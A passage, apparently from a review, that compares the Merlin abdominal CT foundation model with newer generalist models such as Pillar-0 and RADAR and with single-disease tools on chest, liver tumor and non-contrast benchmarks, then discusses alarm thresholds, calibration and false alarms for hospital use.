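The team kept Merlin frozen and trained a separate linear probe for each condition. It gave extra weight to the rarer answer, so that a probe couldn't do well in training by always answering "absent". It then did the same with three other models:

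- **CT-CLIP** learned from chest scans and their reports. Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography*, introduced it together with CT-RATE, a public dataset of 25,692 chest scans taken without contrast dye.
- **M3FM** is a model for lung cancer screening. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Clinical Oncology* describes how it combines low-dose CT with demographic information and health records.
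- **CT-FM** learned from 148,000 scans without any text. Pai, Hadzic and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Models for Computed Tomography*, presented it as a general model for CT.

Merlin's average AUROC was 24.7% higher than CT-CLIP's, 14.0% higher than M3FM's, and about the same as CT-FM's. These percentages are relative, so if Merlin scored 0.80, CT-CLIP would have scored about 0.64 and M3FM about 0.70.

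The result shows that Merlin's features contain a lot of information about the chest. But the probes were trained on almost four times as many scans as Merlin was, all from the same hospital as the test scans. A hospital with only a few hundred labelled chest scans shouldn't expect the same performance.

The test also left out some of what the other models can do. Hamamci and colleagues designed CT-CLIP for use without task-specific training. M3FM normally uses information about the patient as well as the scan, and a probe on its image features would omit the patient information.

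### Was the chest really new to Merlin?

Merlin's training scans showed part of the chest, because an abdominal scan usually includes the bottom of the lungs and part of the heart. Radiologists describe these areas in their reports, which the team split into 12 sections for training, including one for the "lower thorax". NIH was therefore wrong to write in its press release that the chest was "completely absent" from the training scans.

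In one of the sample Stanford reports in *Merlin*, such a section describes fluid around both lungs, with collapsed or solid-looking (consolidated) lung tissue beside it. All three findings are among the 24 chest conditions. Two of the 24 are liver conditions, cysts and masses, which are included because chest scans usually show the top of the liver.

Merlin was not trained on the upper lungs or the large vessels above the heart, so its performance on the chest is notable, but it started with an advantage on several of the conditions.

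The release also says that Merlin matched or beat models "trained exclusively on chest scans". This is wrong for CT-FM, the only one of the three models that Merlin did not beat. Pai and colleagues trained CT-FM on scans from 69 collections in a public archive of cancer imaging. Most were chest scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, but a few were head scans. The researchers also tested the model on the head and the abdomen.

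CT-FM's training may also have suited this test poorly. The model learned to match two altered copies of the same small block of a scan and to distinguish them from other blocks in that scan. This rewards telling a heart from a liver more than telling a diseased heart from a healthy one. Pai and colleagues chose the final version by how well it outlined organs, and they list diagnosis among abilities still to be explored. On Merlin's own split of the TotalSegmentator data, they report a Dice score of 0.906 for CT-FM and 0.862 for Merlin.

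### The chest, from written descriptions alone

Merlin looks much weaker without a trained classifier. *NV-Reason-CT* reports a zero-shot test on 3,002 image volumes from CT-RATE covering 18 chest abnormalities. Merlin's average AUROC was 0.662 and its F1 was 0.358.

Small changes in wording also affected the result. The AUROC of 0.662 came from pairs such as "emphysema is present" and "no emphysema". When the researchers replaced the second phrase with "emphysema is not present", the AUROC fell to 0.593. The original wording is closer to that of Stanford's reports.

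The developers of VoxelFM, the CT model trained without reports, had already trained classifiers on Merlin's frozen features for the same 18 abnormalities. They used almost the same test set, from before the dataset's curators removed 37 volumes that didn't show the chest. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* reports an AUROC of 0.798 for Merlin with these classifiers.

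| Model | Zero-shot AUROC | AUROC with trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin | 0.662 | 0.798 |
| CT-CLIP | 0.733 | 0.574 |

Merlin's features are better for training a classifier, but CT-CLIP did better in the zero-shot test, so a user with no labelled chest scans would be better off with CT-CLIP. CT-CLIP had an advantage in that test, though, because it had trained on other scans from CT-RATE.

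### Why do the two methods disagree?

Both methods use the image encoder's output. A trained classifier learns from labelled scans which features go with emphysema. Zero-shot classification instead relies on the text encoder to link image features to emphysema, and Merlin's text encoder learned from reports on abdominal scans.

A simplified example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a scan's embedding has only two numbers, one reflecting lung damage and the other how ill the patient is in general. The phrases about emphysema give lung damage a weight of 0.2 and general illness a weight of 1, because the training reports mostly mentioned damaged lungs in very ill patients. A classifier trained on labelled chest scans puts all its weight on lung damage.

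| Patient | Lung damage | General illness | Zero-shot score | Trained classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, emphysema | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| B, emphysema | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.7 |
| C, no emphysema | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.3 |
| D, no emphysema | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.2 |

The trained classifier ranks both patients with emphysema above both patients without it, for an AUROC of 1. The zero-shot scores rank two of the four pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The embedding contained the information needed to separate the two groups, but the phrases gave it too little weight.

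This doesn't explain why CT-CLIP's trained classifiers scored lower than CT-CLIP did zero-shot. The cause is probably in the classifiers, as with Merlin's own linear probe on the Stanford findings. Either the features VoxelFM's developers used or the way they trained the classifiers could have lowered the scores. They acknowledge that their method differs from the one CT-CLIP's developers use. The Merlin team's 24.7% lead over CT-CLIP also comes from trained classifiers, so it may partly have the same cause.

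Even with trained classifiers, Merlin still performs poorly on some chest tasks. On a public dataset for pulmonary embolism, Merlin's AUROC was 0.597, while VoxelFM's was 0.760. A clot may be visible in only a small part of the scan, and most of the arteries involved lie above the area Merlin was trained on. In a test of locating lung nodules, Merlin's error was about 20 mm, compared with 8 mm for VoxelFM.

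Merlin's performance also depends on the number of labeled scans used for training. For detecting COVID-19, its AUROC was 0.76 with all the training scans but 0.54 with a fifth of them (184 scans). VoxelFM reached 0.74 with the same 184. VoxelFM's developers ran these tests themselves, but they froze every model and trained the same kinds of classifier for each.

### Scans without contrast dye

The CT-RATE scans also differ from Merlin's training data because they were taken without contrast dye. Only 0.26% of the Stanford scans, about 66 of 25,528, were taken without it. Some patients can't have the dye because of kidney disease or an allergy, and some hospitals can't afford it or get a steady supply.

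*A Multi-Center Benchmark for Abdominal Disease Diagnosis and Report Generation* (2026) tested Merlin on abdominal scans of 1,254 patients at two Egyptian centers. Each patient had a scan without dye and scans with it. The researchers took the correct diagnoses from the reports on the scans with dye, then measured how well models could identify them from the scan without dye.

The models were trained on 760 patients from the first center and tested on 219 others from that center and 169 from the second. The diagnosis test covered 53 conditions in 15 organs. It compared Merlin with Pillar-0, a newer model trained on several body regions, and M3D, a general model for 3D medical images.

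| Model | Scans used | AUROC, first center | AUROC, second center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin | Without dye | 0.691 | 0.631 |
| Merlin | Several phases | 0.765 | 0.686 |
| Pillar-0 | Without dye | 0.690 | 0.627 |
| Pillar-0 | Several phases | 0.738 | 0.667 |
| M3D | Without dye | 0.662 | 0.593 |
| M3D | Several phases | 0.697 | 0.624 |

Merlin and Pillar-0 performed almost equally on the scans without dye. Both scored about 0.06 lower at the second center, so even a model that a hospital has adapted to its own patients may need more work before another hospital uses it.

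Merlin's score drops from 0.765 to 0.691 on scans without dye. Guessing would score 0.5, so Merlin's lead over guessing falls from 0.265 to 0.191, and it keeps about 72% of that lead. The researchers conclude that it keeps over 90% of its diagnostic power because they divide 0.691 by 0.765 without subtracting the guessing score.

The drop in Merlin's score without dye varies greatly between organs. For the liver, the score fell only from 0.747 with dye to 0.740 without it at the first center. For the pancreas, it fell from 0.838 to 0.762 at the first center and from 0.863 to 0.616 at the second. The second center had only 169 patients, so some conditions must have had very few cases, which makes the scores for single organs uncertain.

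### Writing reports in a new hospital

The benchmark also tested report writing from the scans without dye. It included two models built for chest CT, CT2Rep and BTB3D. The table gives GREEN scores out of 100, before and after training on the 760 Egyptian patients.

| Model | First center, before | First center, after | Second center, before | Second center, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin | 6.3 | 35.0 | 5.0 | 26.6 |
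| M3D | 1.7 | 35.6 | 1.3 | 24.2 |
| BTB3D | – | 36.7 | – | 29.1 |
| CT2Rep | – | 65.0 | – | 40.5 |

Merlin's score rose more than fivefold at both centers. Some of that gain must come from learning the local reporting style, because the Egyptian reports use their own stock phrases for normal organs, which a model trained at Stanford would not produce.

Merlin's earlier training on abdominal scans gave it no clear advantage after further training. M3D caught up with it at the first center, and CT2Rep, which was first trained on chest scans, did far better at both. GREEN is an unreliable measure, but CT2Rep also beat Merlin on the strictest version of RadGraph, by 44.1 to 30.2 at the first center and 22.3 to 16.9 at the second.

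Training can't supply information that the scan lacks. Doctors identify some liver tumors by how quickly they take up and lose dye, and the researchers acknowledge that a single scan without dye can't show this. Yet they praise a generated report for correctly stating that the portal vein, which carries blood to the liver, was open and free of clots, which radiologists normally rely on dye to confirm. Most patients have an open portal vein, so the model could have been right just by repeating a common phrase from its training reports.

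## How does Merlin compare with newer generalist models and single-disease tools?

Two newer general models, Pillar-0 and RADAR, have beaten Merlin on the same scans. Pillar-0 scored slightly higher on 202 findings in Stanford's own data, and RADAR was far better at telling liver tumors apart. Single-disease tools are harder to compare with Merlin because their developers mostly tested them on different patients. In the closest comparison, on liver tumors, the best model built for the task scored higher than Merlin but lower than RADAR.

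### Three newer generalists

*Pillar-0* (Agrawal, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for CT and breast MRI from UC Berkeley and UC San Francisco (UCSF). Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy, built RADAR with a Zhejiang University hospital and other institutions. *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), reports that *Science* published the work on 18 September 2026. The University of Pennsylvania's health system announced its model, Percival, in October 2026 in *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (Penn Medicine, 2026).

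| Model | Training scans | Learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin | 15,331 abdominal CT | Reports and diagnosis codes |
| Pillar-0 | 42,990 abdominal, 86,411 chest and 14,348 head CT; 11,543 breast MRI | Reports |
| RADAR | More than 400,000 abdominal CT | Reports, matched organ by organ |
| Percival | About 400,000 CT | Reports |

Percival had 26 times as many scans as Merlin but only about 4.5 times as many patients. Its scans came from roughly 50,000 people, about eight scans each, while Merlin's training set had 11,010 patients with an average of 1.4. The scan count therefore overstates Percival's advantage, because repeat scans of one person add less than scans of someone new.

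Percival is also the hardest of the three to compare with Merlin. The preprint *Generalizable CT Vision-Language Modeling for Population Health and Disease Risk* describes tests on more than 20,000 people kept out of training. Percival's embeddings reflected body size, laboratory results, later survival and many diagnoses, including some that doctors don't usually assess on CT.

Penn Medicine also says that Percival flagged pancreatic cancer, cirrhosis and bacterial pneumonia much more reliably than TotalSegmentator. This is a weak comparison because TotalSegmentator is designed to outline anatomy, not diagnose infections. The announcement doesn't mention a test against Merlin. Percival is still in preclinical testing, and its developers hope to test it in early 2027 with the aim of putting it into regular use.

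### Pillar-0 on Stanford's scans

Agrawal and colleagues built a test from 366 findings chosen by radiologists. A language model marked each finding as present or absent in each radiology report. The researchers then froze the encoder of every image model in the comparison and trained one linear probe per finding.

The tests on the Stanford dataset covered 202 findings. The other models in the table are general medical models from Google (MedGemma), Microsoft (MedImageInsight) and Alibaba (Lingshu), and all three process a scan slice by slice.

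| Model | Pretraining data | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu | Mixed medical images | 0.721 |
| MedGemma | Mixed medical images | 0.726 |
| MedImageInsight | Mixed medical images | 0.749 |
| Merlin | Stanford | 0.806 |
| Pillar-0 | UCSF | 0.822 |
| Pillar-0, retrained | Stanford only | 0.822 |
| Pillar-0, trained further | UCSF, then Stanford | 0.849 |

The version of Pillar-0 trained only on Stanford scans did just as well as the one trained on UCSF's larger collection, so data size doesn't explain Pillar-0's lead of 0.016. The Stanford version also didn't use diagnosis codes, which fits the Merlin team's finding that the codes add little.

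The better explanation is how Pillar-0 handles density and text. It receives several copies of each scan, each covering a narrower range of densities, much as a radiologist switches between display settings for lung, bone and soft tissue. A difference of 40 Hounsfield units is 0.02 on Merlin's single scale but 0.10 in a copy that covers only 400 units. When the researchers gave Pillar-0 one plain scale instead, its AUROC dropped to 0.776.

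Pillar-0's text encoder is a language model with 8 billion parameters. The AUROC dropped to 0.766 with a text encoder of 125 million parameters, which is close to the size of Merlin's. Both reduced versions scored below Merlin, so Pillar-0's newer image network alone gave no visible advantage.

More data did help once Pillar-0 had also trained on Stanford scans. The combined version scored 0.849, well above the scores from either hospital's data alone.

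The gap between Pillar-0 and Merlin depends heavily on where the test scans came from. On UCSF's abdominal scans, Pillar-0 averaged 0.864 and the runner-up, MedGemma, averaged 0.779. Since Merlin can't have beaten the runner-up, it trailed Pillar-0 by at least 0.085, more than five times the gap at Stanford. Pillar-0 had trained on UCSF scans and Merlin had not. On the Egyptian scans without contrast dye, which neither model had trained on, the two scored almost the same.

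Merlin ranked first on six of the 366 findings at UCSF, but many of the 366 concern the head, chest or breast, where Merlin had little or no training. That limitation also applies to a test on detecting bleeding in the brain, for which the researchers fine-tuned each model. Pillar-0 reached an AUROC of 0.95 with 2.5% of the training scans, while Merlin needed 75% and a network pretrained on ordinary videos needed 50%. Merlin's training on abdominal scans therefore gave it no advantage on head scans.

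The same group designed Pillar-0 and the test, which could favor the model. The test's labels also count a finding as absent whenever the report doesn't mention it, which Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge as a source of error.

### RADAR and the 26 radiologists

RADAR first locates the organs on a scan, a step Merlin lacks, and then matches each organ with the part of the report that describes it. Its training data contains 15 million such pairs, according to its developers' download page, *RADAR*.

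澎湃新闻 reports an average AUROC of 0.913 for 146 conditions in 18 organs, from nearly 40,000 routine examinations. In independent tests, Merlin mostly scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on 30 findings. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the lists of findings, the patients and the labels all differ. Any model will have a higher average on a list with many findings that are easy to spot.

DAMO's researchers also ran a reader study in which RADAR and 26 radiologists judged the same scans from 300 patients. The radiologists, 11 senior and 15 junior, came from 14 institutions. RADAR's average performance was better than that of 23 of them. The other three, all senior, did slightly better than RADAR.

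When the radiologists read scans with RADAR's help, their sensitivity, the share of cases they caught, rose by about 10%, and their reading time per case fell by 30.7%. In some of the tests, junior radiologists with RADAR caught more cases than senior ones.

These results are stronger evidence of usefulness than a score on archived scans, because they measure what happens when doctors use the model. They still need some caution, because a radiologist outside a study usually knows the patient's symptoms, history and laboratory results, which makes the job easier. Sensitivity can also rise simply because readers flag more scans, and 澎湃新闻 gives no matching figure for false alarms.

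RADAR's developers trained a version called RADAR+ from scratch on Merlin's training scans and released it. Comparing RADAR+ with Merlin on the Stanford test set would best separate the effect of RADAR's method from that of its very large dataset. If RADAR+ did better, the improvement would be due to the method. *RADAR* lists the files for RADAR+ but reports no scores for it.

### Naming a liver tumor

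Identifying a lump in the liver is harder for a radiologist than detecting it. Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tested RADAR and Merlin on this harder task in *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation*. They work at the University of Tokyo and Jichi Medical University and did not help build either model.

They used a public dataset of 517 patients from Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing, with four types of tumor:

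- Hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver (103 patients).
- Intrahepatic cholangiocarcinoma, a cancer of the bile ducts inside the liver (100 patients).
- Metastases, which had spread from the breast or the bowel (218 patients).
- Hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels (96 patients).

The most serious mistake is calling a cancer a hemangioma, because a hemangioma usually needs no further tests, so the patient may go home untreated.

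Each patient had four scans, one before receiving contrast dye and three as the dye passed through the arteries, through the portal vein and out of the tissue. Together, the scans show how a tumor takes up and loses the dye.

#### The models as released

The researchers first chose the tumor type with the highest score in each model's existing outputs. On the portal venous scans, RADAR's accuracy was 54.4%, and it misclassified 129 of the 421 cancers (31%) as hemangiomas. Its accuracy in the other phases was between 31% and 42%.

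RADAR scores each finding separately and wasn't trained to make scores comparable across findings, so a 0.6 for hemangioma may not mean the same as a 0.6 for cancer. A model can rank patients well on every finding and still choose badly between findings. This limits the "expert-level" label, which is based on separate yes-or-no judgments.

Merlin has no phenotype for liver hemangioma, so the researchers excluded patients with that diagnosis and tested it on three other types of liver lesion. Merlin was right 45.6% of the time, which is lower than the 52% it would have scored by always answering "metastasis".

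That result probably understates Merlin's ability. The researchers used phecode 155.1 for hepatocellular carcinoma and phecode 155 for cholangiocarcinoma, but 155 is the broader category that contains 155.1. Merlin's training labels marked the broader phenotype as present whenever the narrower one was, so a perfectly consistent model would never score 155.1 above 155 and would never classify a case as hepatocellular carcinoma. Yamagishi and colleagues note the overlap and call both codes stand-ins. They did not try written descriptions, with which Merlin might have performed better.

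#### With a trained classifier

The researchers next froze both models and trained linear probes on features from all four phases. They used cross-validation, in which every patient is in the test group at some point. The table shows the share of each tumor type that the probes identified.

| Tumor type | Patients | Merlin | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatocellular carcinoma | 103 | 47.6% | 76.7% |
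| Cholangiocarcinoma | 100 | 26.0% | 60.0% |
| Metastasis | 218 | 82.1% | 84.9% |
| Hemangioma | 96 | 63.5% | 92.7% |
| All | 517 | 60.9% | 79.9% |

Merlin and RADAR perform almost equally on metastases, the largest group, and nearly all of RADAR's lead comes from the other three types. RADAR's probe misclassified 5 of the 421 cancers as hemangiomas, compared with 39 for Merlin's.

So both models contain much more information about tumor type than their released outputs show. The probe improved Merlin's results by 19 points on the three cancer types. It improved RADAR's by 22 points, even when it used only the portal venous scans.

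The probes may also use clues outside the tumor, as the researchers acknowledge. All the breast cancer patients were women, two-thirds of the patients with hepatocellular carcinoma had cirrhosis, and the hemangioma patients were the youngest group. If anything, such clues should have favored Merlin, because its features cover the whole abdomen and pelvis, while RADAR's probe used only liver features.

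#### Against models built for the task

The team that published the dataset had already trained task-specific models on it. According to Yamagishi and colleagues, the best of them was right 70.6% of the time. It was a radiomics model, and it beat several deep networks. In radiomics, a program first measures set properties of the tumor, such as its shape and texture, and a simple classifier then sorts the measurements.

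The table adds Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Method | Input | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "metastasis" | – | 42.2% | 0 |
| Merlin with a linear probe | Whole scan | 60.9% | 0.43 |
| Best task-specific model | Tumor, cut out with an outline | 70.6% | 0.56 |
| RADAR with a linear probe | Liver features | 79.9% | 0.72 |

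The task-specific models had an advantage because outlines supplied with the dataset gave them the tumor's location. The benchmark also counted individual tumors instead of patients and included only tumors between 10 and 150 mm, so the ranking in the table is only suggestive. Merlin scored about ten points below a fairly old-fashioned specialized method.

#### At another hospital

The researchers ran an outside test on 82 arterial-phase scans from a hospital in Jiangsu, China. The labels combined the two cancers that start in the liver, leaving three categories. They trained new probes on the arterial scans from Beijing and applied them unchanged to the Jiangsu scans, then recalibrated the probes' outputs using some of the Jiangsu scans.

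| Method | RADAR accuracy | Cancers called hemangioma | Merlin accuracy | Cancers called hemangioma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released outputs | 72.0% | 8 of 47 | – | – |
| Probe from Beijing | 65.9% | 0 of 47 | 32.9% | 4 of 47 |
| Probe, recalibrated | 76.8% | 6 of 47 | 57.3% | 22 of 47 |

Merlin's transferred probe scored 32.9%, lower than the 42.7% it would have scored by always answering "hemangioma". It labeled 34 of the 35 hemangiomas as cancer. Recalibration raised its accuracy, but the probe then labeled nearly half of the cancers harmless. Because the test had only 82 scans, the 95% confidence interval for the 32.9% is wide, from 23% to 43%.

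The change of hospital seems a more likely cause of Merlin's poor performance than the change of scan phase. Yamagishi and colleagues suggest that phase was the cause, because 97% of Merlin's training scans were from the portal venous phase. But in their Beijing results, a Merlin probe classified five tumor types with 51.5% accuracy on arterial scans and 53.7% on portal venous scans, a difference of only 2.2 percentage points.

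They also suggest that RADAR leads overall because its training set is 28 times larger and it has separate features for the liver. Slice thickness may also contribute. Both hospitals supplied slices 5 mm thick. RADAR's standard preparation uses 5 mm spacing, while hardly any of Merlin's training scans had slices thicker than 3 mm. The study can't separate these causes, and its result on liver tumors doesn't show that RADAR is better at other tasks.

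### Training Merlin for one cancer

A hospital can also train Merlin further on its own scans, as researchers at Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan did for hepatocellular carcinoma. Their study, *Efficient Self-Supervised Adaptation of 3D Abdominal Vision-Language Model*, used 3,599 portal venous scans, 1,713 of them from patients with the cancer. The researchers continued training Merlin to match scans with reports, as it was originally trained to do, rather than training it on the diagnoses. They then compared each test scan with phrases that described the cancer as present or absent.

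They tried two methods. Full fine-tuning adjusted the whole model, and a lighter method adjusted about 1% of its parameters.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin as released | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Merlin, lighter training | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Merlin, full fine-tuning | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

About 43% of the test scans came from patients with the cancer, so always answering "present" would give an F1 of 0.60. The released model scored only slightly higher. Further training improved it a great deal, and also raised BiomedCLIP's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.74.

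Dedicated detectors still look better. The researchers cite a 2023 review of deep learning for this cancer in which supervised models averaged an AUROC of 0.95. Those models were trained on expert labels, often with the tumors outlined, and other groups tested them on different patients. The 0.13 gap is large, but easier test sets could explain part of it.

The published scores have been corrected. Merlin's standard preparation adds blank slices to a short scan until it has 160. At this hospital, scans of patients with the cancer tended to have a different number of slices from the rest, so a model could use the amount of blank space to predict the cancer. The researchers noticed this after publication, cropped the scans around the liver, stretched them to 160 slices instead of padding them, and got lower scores. Anyone who adapts Merlin with its standard preparation could have the same problem.

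Specializing a general model can also weaken its other abilities. Merlin's F1 on the VerSe scans of spinal fractures was 0.76 before the liver training, 0.65 after the lighter method and 0.31 after full fine-tuning.

Even before this apparently severe forgetting, Merlin's score showed little skill at finding fractures. The results imply that about 65% of these scans showed a fracture, so always answering "present" would score 0.79. Merlin flagged nearly every scan before full fine-tuning and very few afterward, and its accuracy fell from 63% to 45%. The test shows that fine-tuning made Merlin less likely to answer "present", but it can't show whether Merlin lost any real skill at finding fractures.

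### Merlin as one part of a system

Some medical questions need measurements, which Merlin doesn't make. *INFORM-CT* (Tankel, Mazor and colleagues, 2026) addresses incidental findings, which are abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan. The American College of Radiology publishes guidelines for these as decision trees. The right response to a spot in the liver depends on its size, density and edges, and on the patient's risk of cancer.

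The system uses one language model to convert a published guideline into a decision tree, and a second to write code that works through the tree and calls other tools. Segmentation tools based on nnU-Net and TotalSegmentator outline the organ and the lesion, and simple routines measure the lesion's diameter, density and border. Merlin assesses features that are hard to measure, such as whether the lesion looks benign or suspicious.

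For comparison, the researchers gave Merlin the whole job. They wrote out every path through the tree as text, added the patient's background, and took the path whose embedding was closest to the scan's. These are the shares of scans for which each method reached the right recommendation:

| Organ | Scans | Guessing | Merlin alone | INFORM-CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 168 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 63.1% |
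| Kidney | 98 | 16.7% | 48.8% | 60.0% |
| Pancreas | 188 | 7.1% | 11.2% | 41.5% |

Merlin alone performed close to chance for the liver and the pancreas. Its reported accuracy of 48.8% for the kidney is doubtful. Tankel and colleagues also report a weighted F1 of 14% for the kidney, but the usual weighted F1 can't be lower than about 32% at that accuracy, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong.

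The comparison put Merlin at a disadvantage. Merlin learned to match scans with descriptions of organs, and a path such as "smaller than 1 cm, low-risk patient, no follow-up" is unlike a radiology report. The researchers also chose scan phases in which the existing segmentation tools could detect lesions, which suited their own system. A language model produced the reference answers by reading each radiologist's report and choosing the matching path, so some of them may be wrong.

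The winning system also includes Merlin, so the result suggests dividing the work between a specialized tool that finds and measures the lesion and a general model that describes it. It doesn't show that specialized models beat general ones. The researchers don't report how the system performs without Merlin, so it's unclear how much Merlin contributes.

### Tools built for a single disease

Sybil is the best-documented specialized tool in these comparisons. It uses one low-dose chest scan to estimate a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years, which radiologists can't do by eye. Mikhael and colleagues published it in 2023, and researchers have since tested it in several health systems.

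Agrawal and colleagues, who include Mikhael, fine-tuned Pillar-0 for the same purpose and called the result Sybil-1.5. Both versions were trained on scans from the National Lung Screening Trial. The table gives the AUROC for predicting a cancer diagnosis within one year.

| Test set | Scans | Sybil | Sybil-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Lung Screening Trial | 6,282 | 0.915 | 0.945 |
| Massachusetts General Hospital | 8,821 | 0.859 | 0.908 |
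| Chang Gung Memorial Hospital | 12,280 | 0.951 | 0.968 |

This is a direct comparison between a strong specialized tool and a model built from a generalist, on the same patients and with outside tests. But Sybil-1.5 is also a specialized tool, since it needed years of follow-up data and marked tumor locations and predicts only lung cancer. The result shows that a general model can be a better starting point for such a tool. The comparison did not include a generalist used as released.

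Radiologists at Asan Medical Center in Seoul helped develop a detector for pancreatic lesions, trained on scans of nearly 900 patients. Health Imaging's *DL model's pancreatic lesion detection in line with that of board-certified radiologists* reports that the detector performed about as well as radiologists on several test sets. The patients in the training group either had lesions serious enough for surgery or had a normal pancreas. Small or ambiguous lesions, which cause most of the difficulty in practice, may therefore be underrepresented.

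Another Korean group built a network to detect appendicitis in emergency patients. The network was at least 90% accurate on scans from the group's own hospital and on scans from other institutions that used another manufacturer's scanners, according to AuntMinnie's *AI algorithm detects appendicitis on CT exams in ER*. Merlin's developers list appendicitis as one of the findings that are hard for their model. Kim, Seo and colleagues chose to detect colorectal cancer in *Artificial Intelligence Model for Detection of Colorectal Cancer* because radiologists sometimes miss bowel tumors that are visible on routine scans.

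The pancreas and appendicitis tools are older than Merlin, so their developers couldn't have tested against it. Their results also can't be compared directly with Merlin's. An accuracy of 90% depends on how many of the patients had appendicitis, while Merlin's F1 for the same condition comes from a test with equal numbers of positive and negative scans. A fair comparison would run both on the same emergency patients. The liver tumor dataset comes closest to that, and the specialized model did better than Merlin on it.

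### Wide coverage or the highest accuracy?

The argument for one general model is that radiologists check every organ for anything abnormal, and a specialized tool helps with only a small fraction of that work. A pancreatic cancer detector, for example, does not help find a kidney tumor. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this is why existing tools have had little effect on radiologists' efficiency.

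DAMO told 澎湃新闻 that a single-disease model usually takes two years to train. At that rate, covering RADAR's 146 conditions with a separate model for each would take 292 years of project time, although one project could reasonably cover several related conditions.

Dedicated models can use methods suited to one question. Some liver tumor models, for example, track how a lesion's brightness changes from phase to phase. RADAR and Merlin process one phase at a time, and Yamagishi and colleagues point out that RADAR still confused cholangiocarcinoma with metastases even when its probe had all four phases.

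Accuracy on each finding also matters more as the list of findings grows. Suppose a model wrongly flags each finding in 5% of the patients who don't have it. A single-disease detector would raise a false alarm in one of every 20 healthy patients, while a model that checks 146 findings would raise an average of about seven per healthy patient, and someone would have to review each one.

DAMO doesn't expect either approach to replace the other. It sees precision as the main value of a single-disease model and coverage as that of a general model, and thinks each suits different clinical situations. It compares RADAR to navigation software that points out what a doctor might overlook and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. DAMO has an interest in how people see RADAR, but this is a modest claim about a model that outscored 23 of 26 radiologists. The liver tumor results also support it, since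 RADAR as released was good at detecting abnormalities but poor at identifying the type of cancer.

The gap in precision may not last, because a general model can be adapted into a more precise one. A linear classifier and a few hundred labelled patients were enough to raise RADAR from 54% to 80% on liver tumors, and Sybil-1.5 improved on a specialized tool that was already good. Yamagishi and colleagues caution that each adapted classifier is a new model and needs its own tests at several hospitals.

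## What would a hospital need before one model replaced several tools?

A hospital would need a tested alarm threshold for every finding, evidence that the model helps with a particular job, and a way to notice when it goes wrong. Merlin's published tests supply little of this. Two companies have US clearance for CT software that flags ten or more abdominal findings, but only to bring urgent scans to a radiologist's attention sooner.

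### From a score to an alarm

AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, but a working tool also needs a threshold score for raising an alarm about a patient. Someone must choose that threshold separately for each finding, because missing a perforated bowel is far worse than missing a harmless cyst. In Merlin's zero-shot method, the wording of the phrases sets the threshold, regardless of how harmful a mistake would be.

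Doctors also need a model's probabilities to be calibrated, so that if it gives 100 patients a 30% probability of appendicitis, about 30 of them have it. Merlin's similarity scores between scans and phrases aren't probabilities, so a hospital would have to convert them using data from its own patients.

Calibrating a model on equal numbers of positive and negative scans would make its probabilities far too high for a rare condition. Suppose the model gives a patient an 80% probability, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 1 patient in 100 has the condition, the true odds are 99 times lower, and the true probability is about 4%.

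Even a well-calibrated model may not help anyone. *Merlin* reports no prospective trial, which would follow new patients as doctors used the model, and doesn't measure whether radiologists work faster or more accurately with it. (RADAR's developers did run a study with radiologists.)

Most products on the market also lack trial evidence. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for studies of every AI device the FDA had authorized by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

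### Six false alarms on a healthy scan

Suppose a detector catches 80% of the patients who have a finding (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 80% of those who don't (its specificity). If 10 of 1,000 patients have the finding, the detector catches 8 of them and raises false alarms for 198 of the other 990. Only 8 of its 206 alarms, about 4%, are correct.

Suppose a hospital runs 30 such detectors on a scan with no findings. Each has a 20% chance of a false alarm, so the scan gets six false alarms on average. If the detectors make their mistakes independently, only about one healthy scan in 800 gets no alarm.

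These hypothetical detectors are better than Merlin as released. Their 80% sensitivity and specificity correspond to an AUROC of 0.88, assuming that scores for scans with and without a finding follow bell curves of equal width. In later studies, Merlin's average AUROC on the 30 findings was at most 0.83.

A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more patients. The table shows the same detector at three settings.

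| Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 990 | Share of alarms that are right | False alarms per healthy scan, 30 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 8 | 198 | 4% | 6 |
| 50% | 95.4% | 5 | 46 | 10% | 1.4 |
| 26% | 99% | 2.6 | 10 | 21% | 0.3 |

At the strictest setting, the detector misses three-quarters of the cases, and most of its alarms are still false. Choosing a better threshold can't make up for poor ranking. Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, gives a similar warning about the company's own product: covering many findings requires higher accuracy than covering one.

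Grouping findings can help. If each of the 30 findings occurs independently in 1% of patients, about 26% of patients have at least one. A single detector for "any of these 30", again with 80% sensitivity and specificity, would catch 208 of the 260 such patients in every 1,000 and raise 148 false alarms. About 58% of its alarms would be correct, though the radiologist would still have to work out which findings were present. The hospital would need to set one threshold for the whole group, because combining the alarms of the 30 separate detectors would flag almost everyone.

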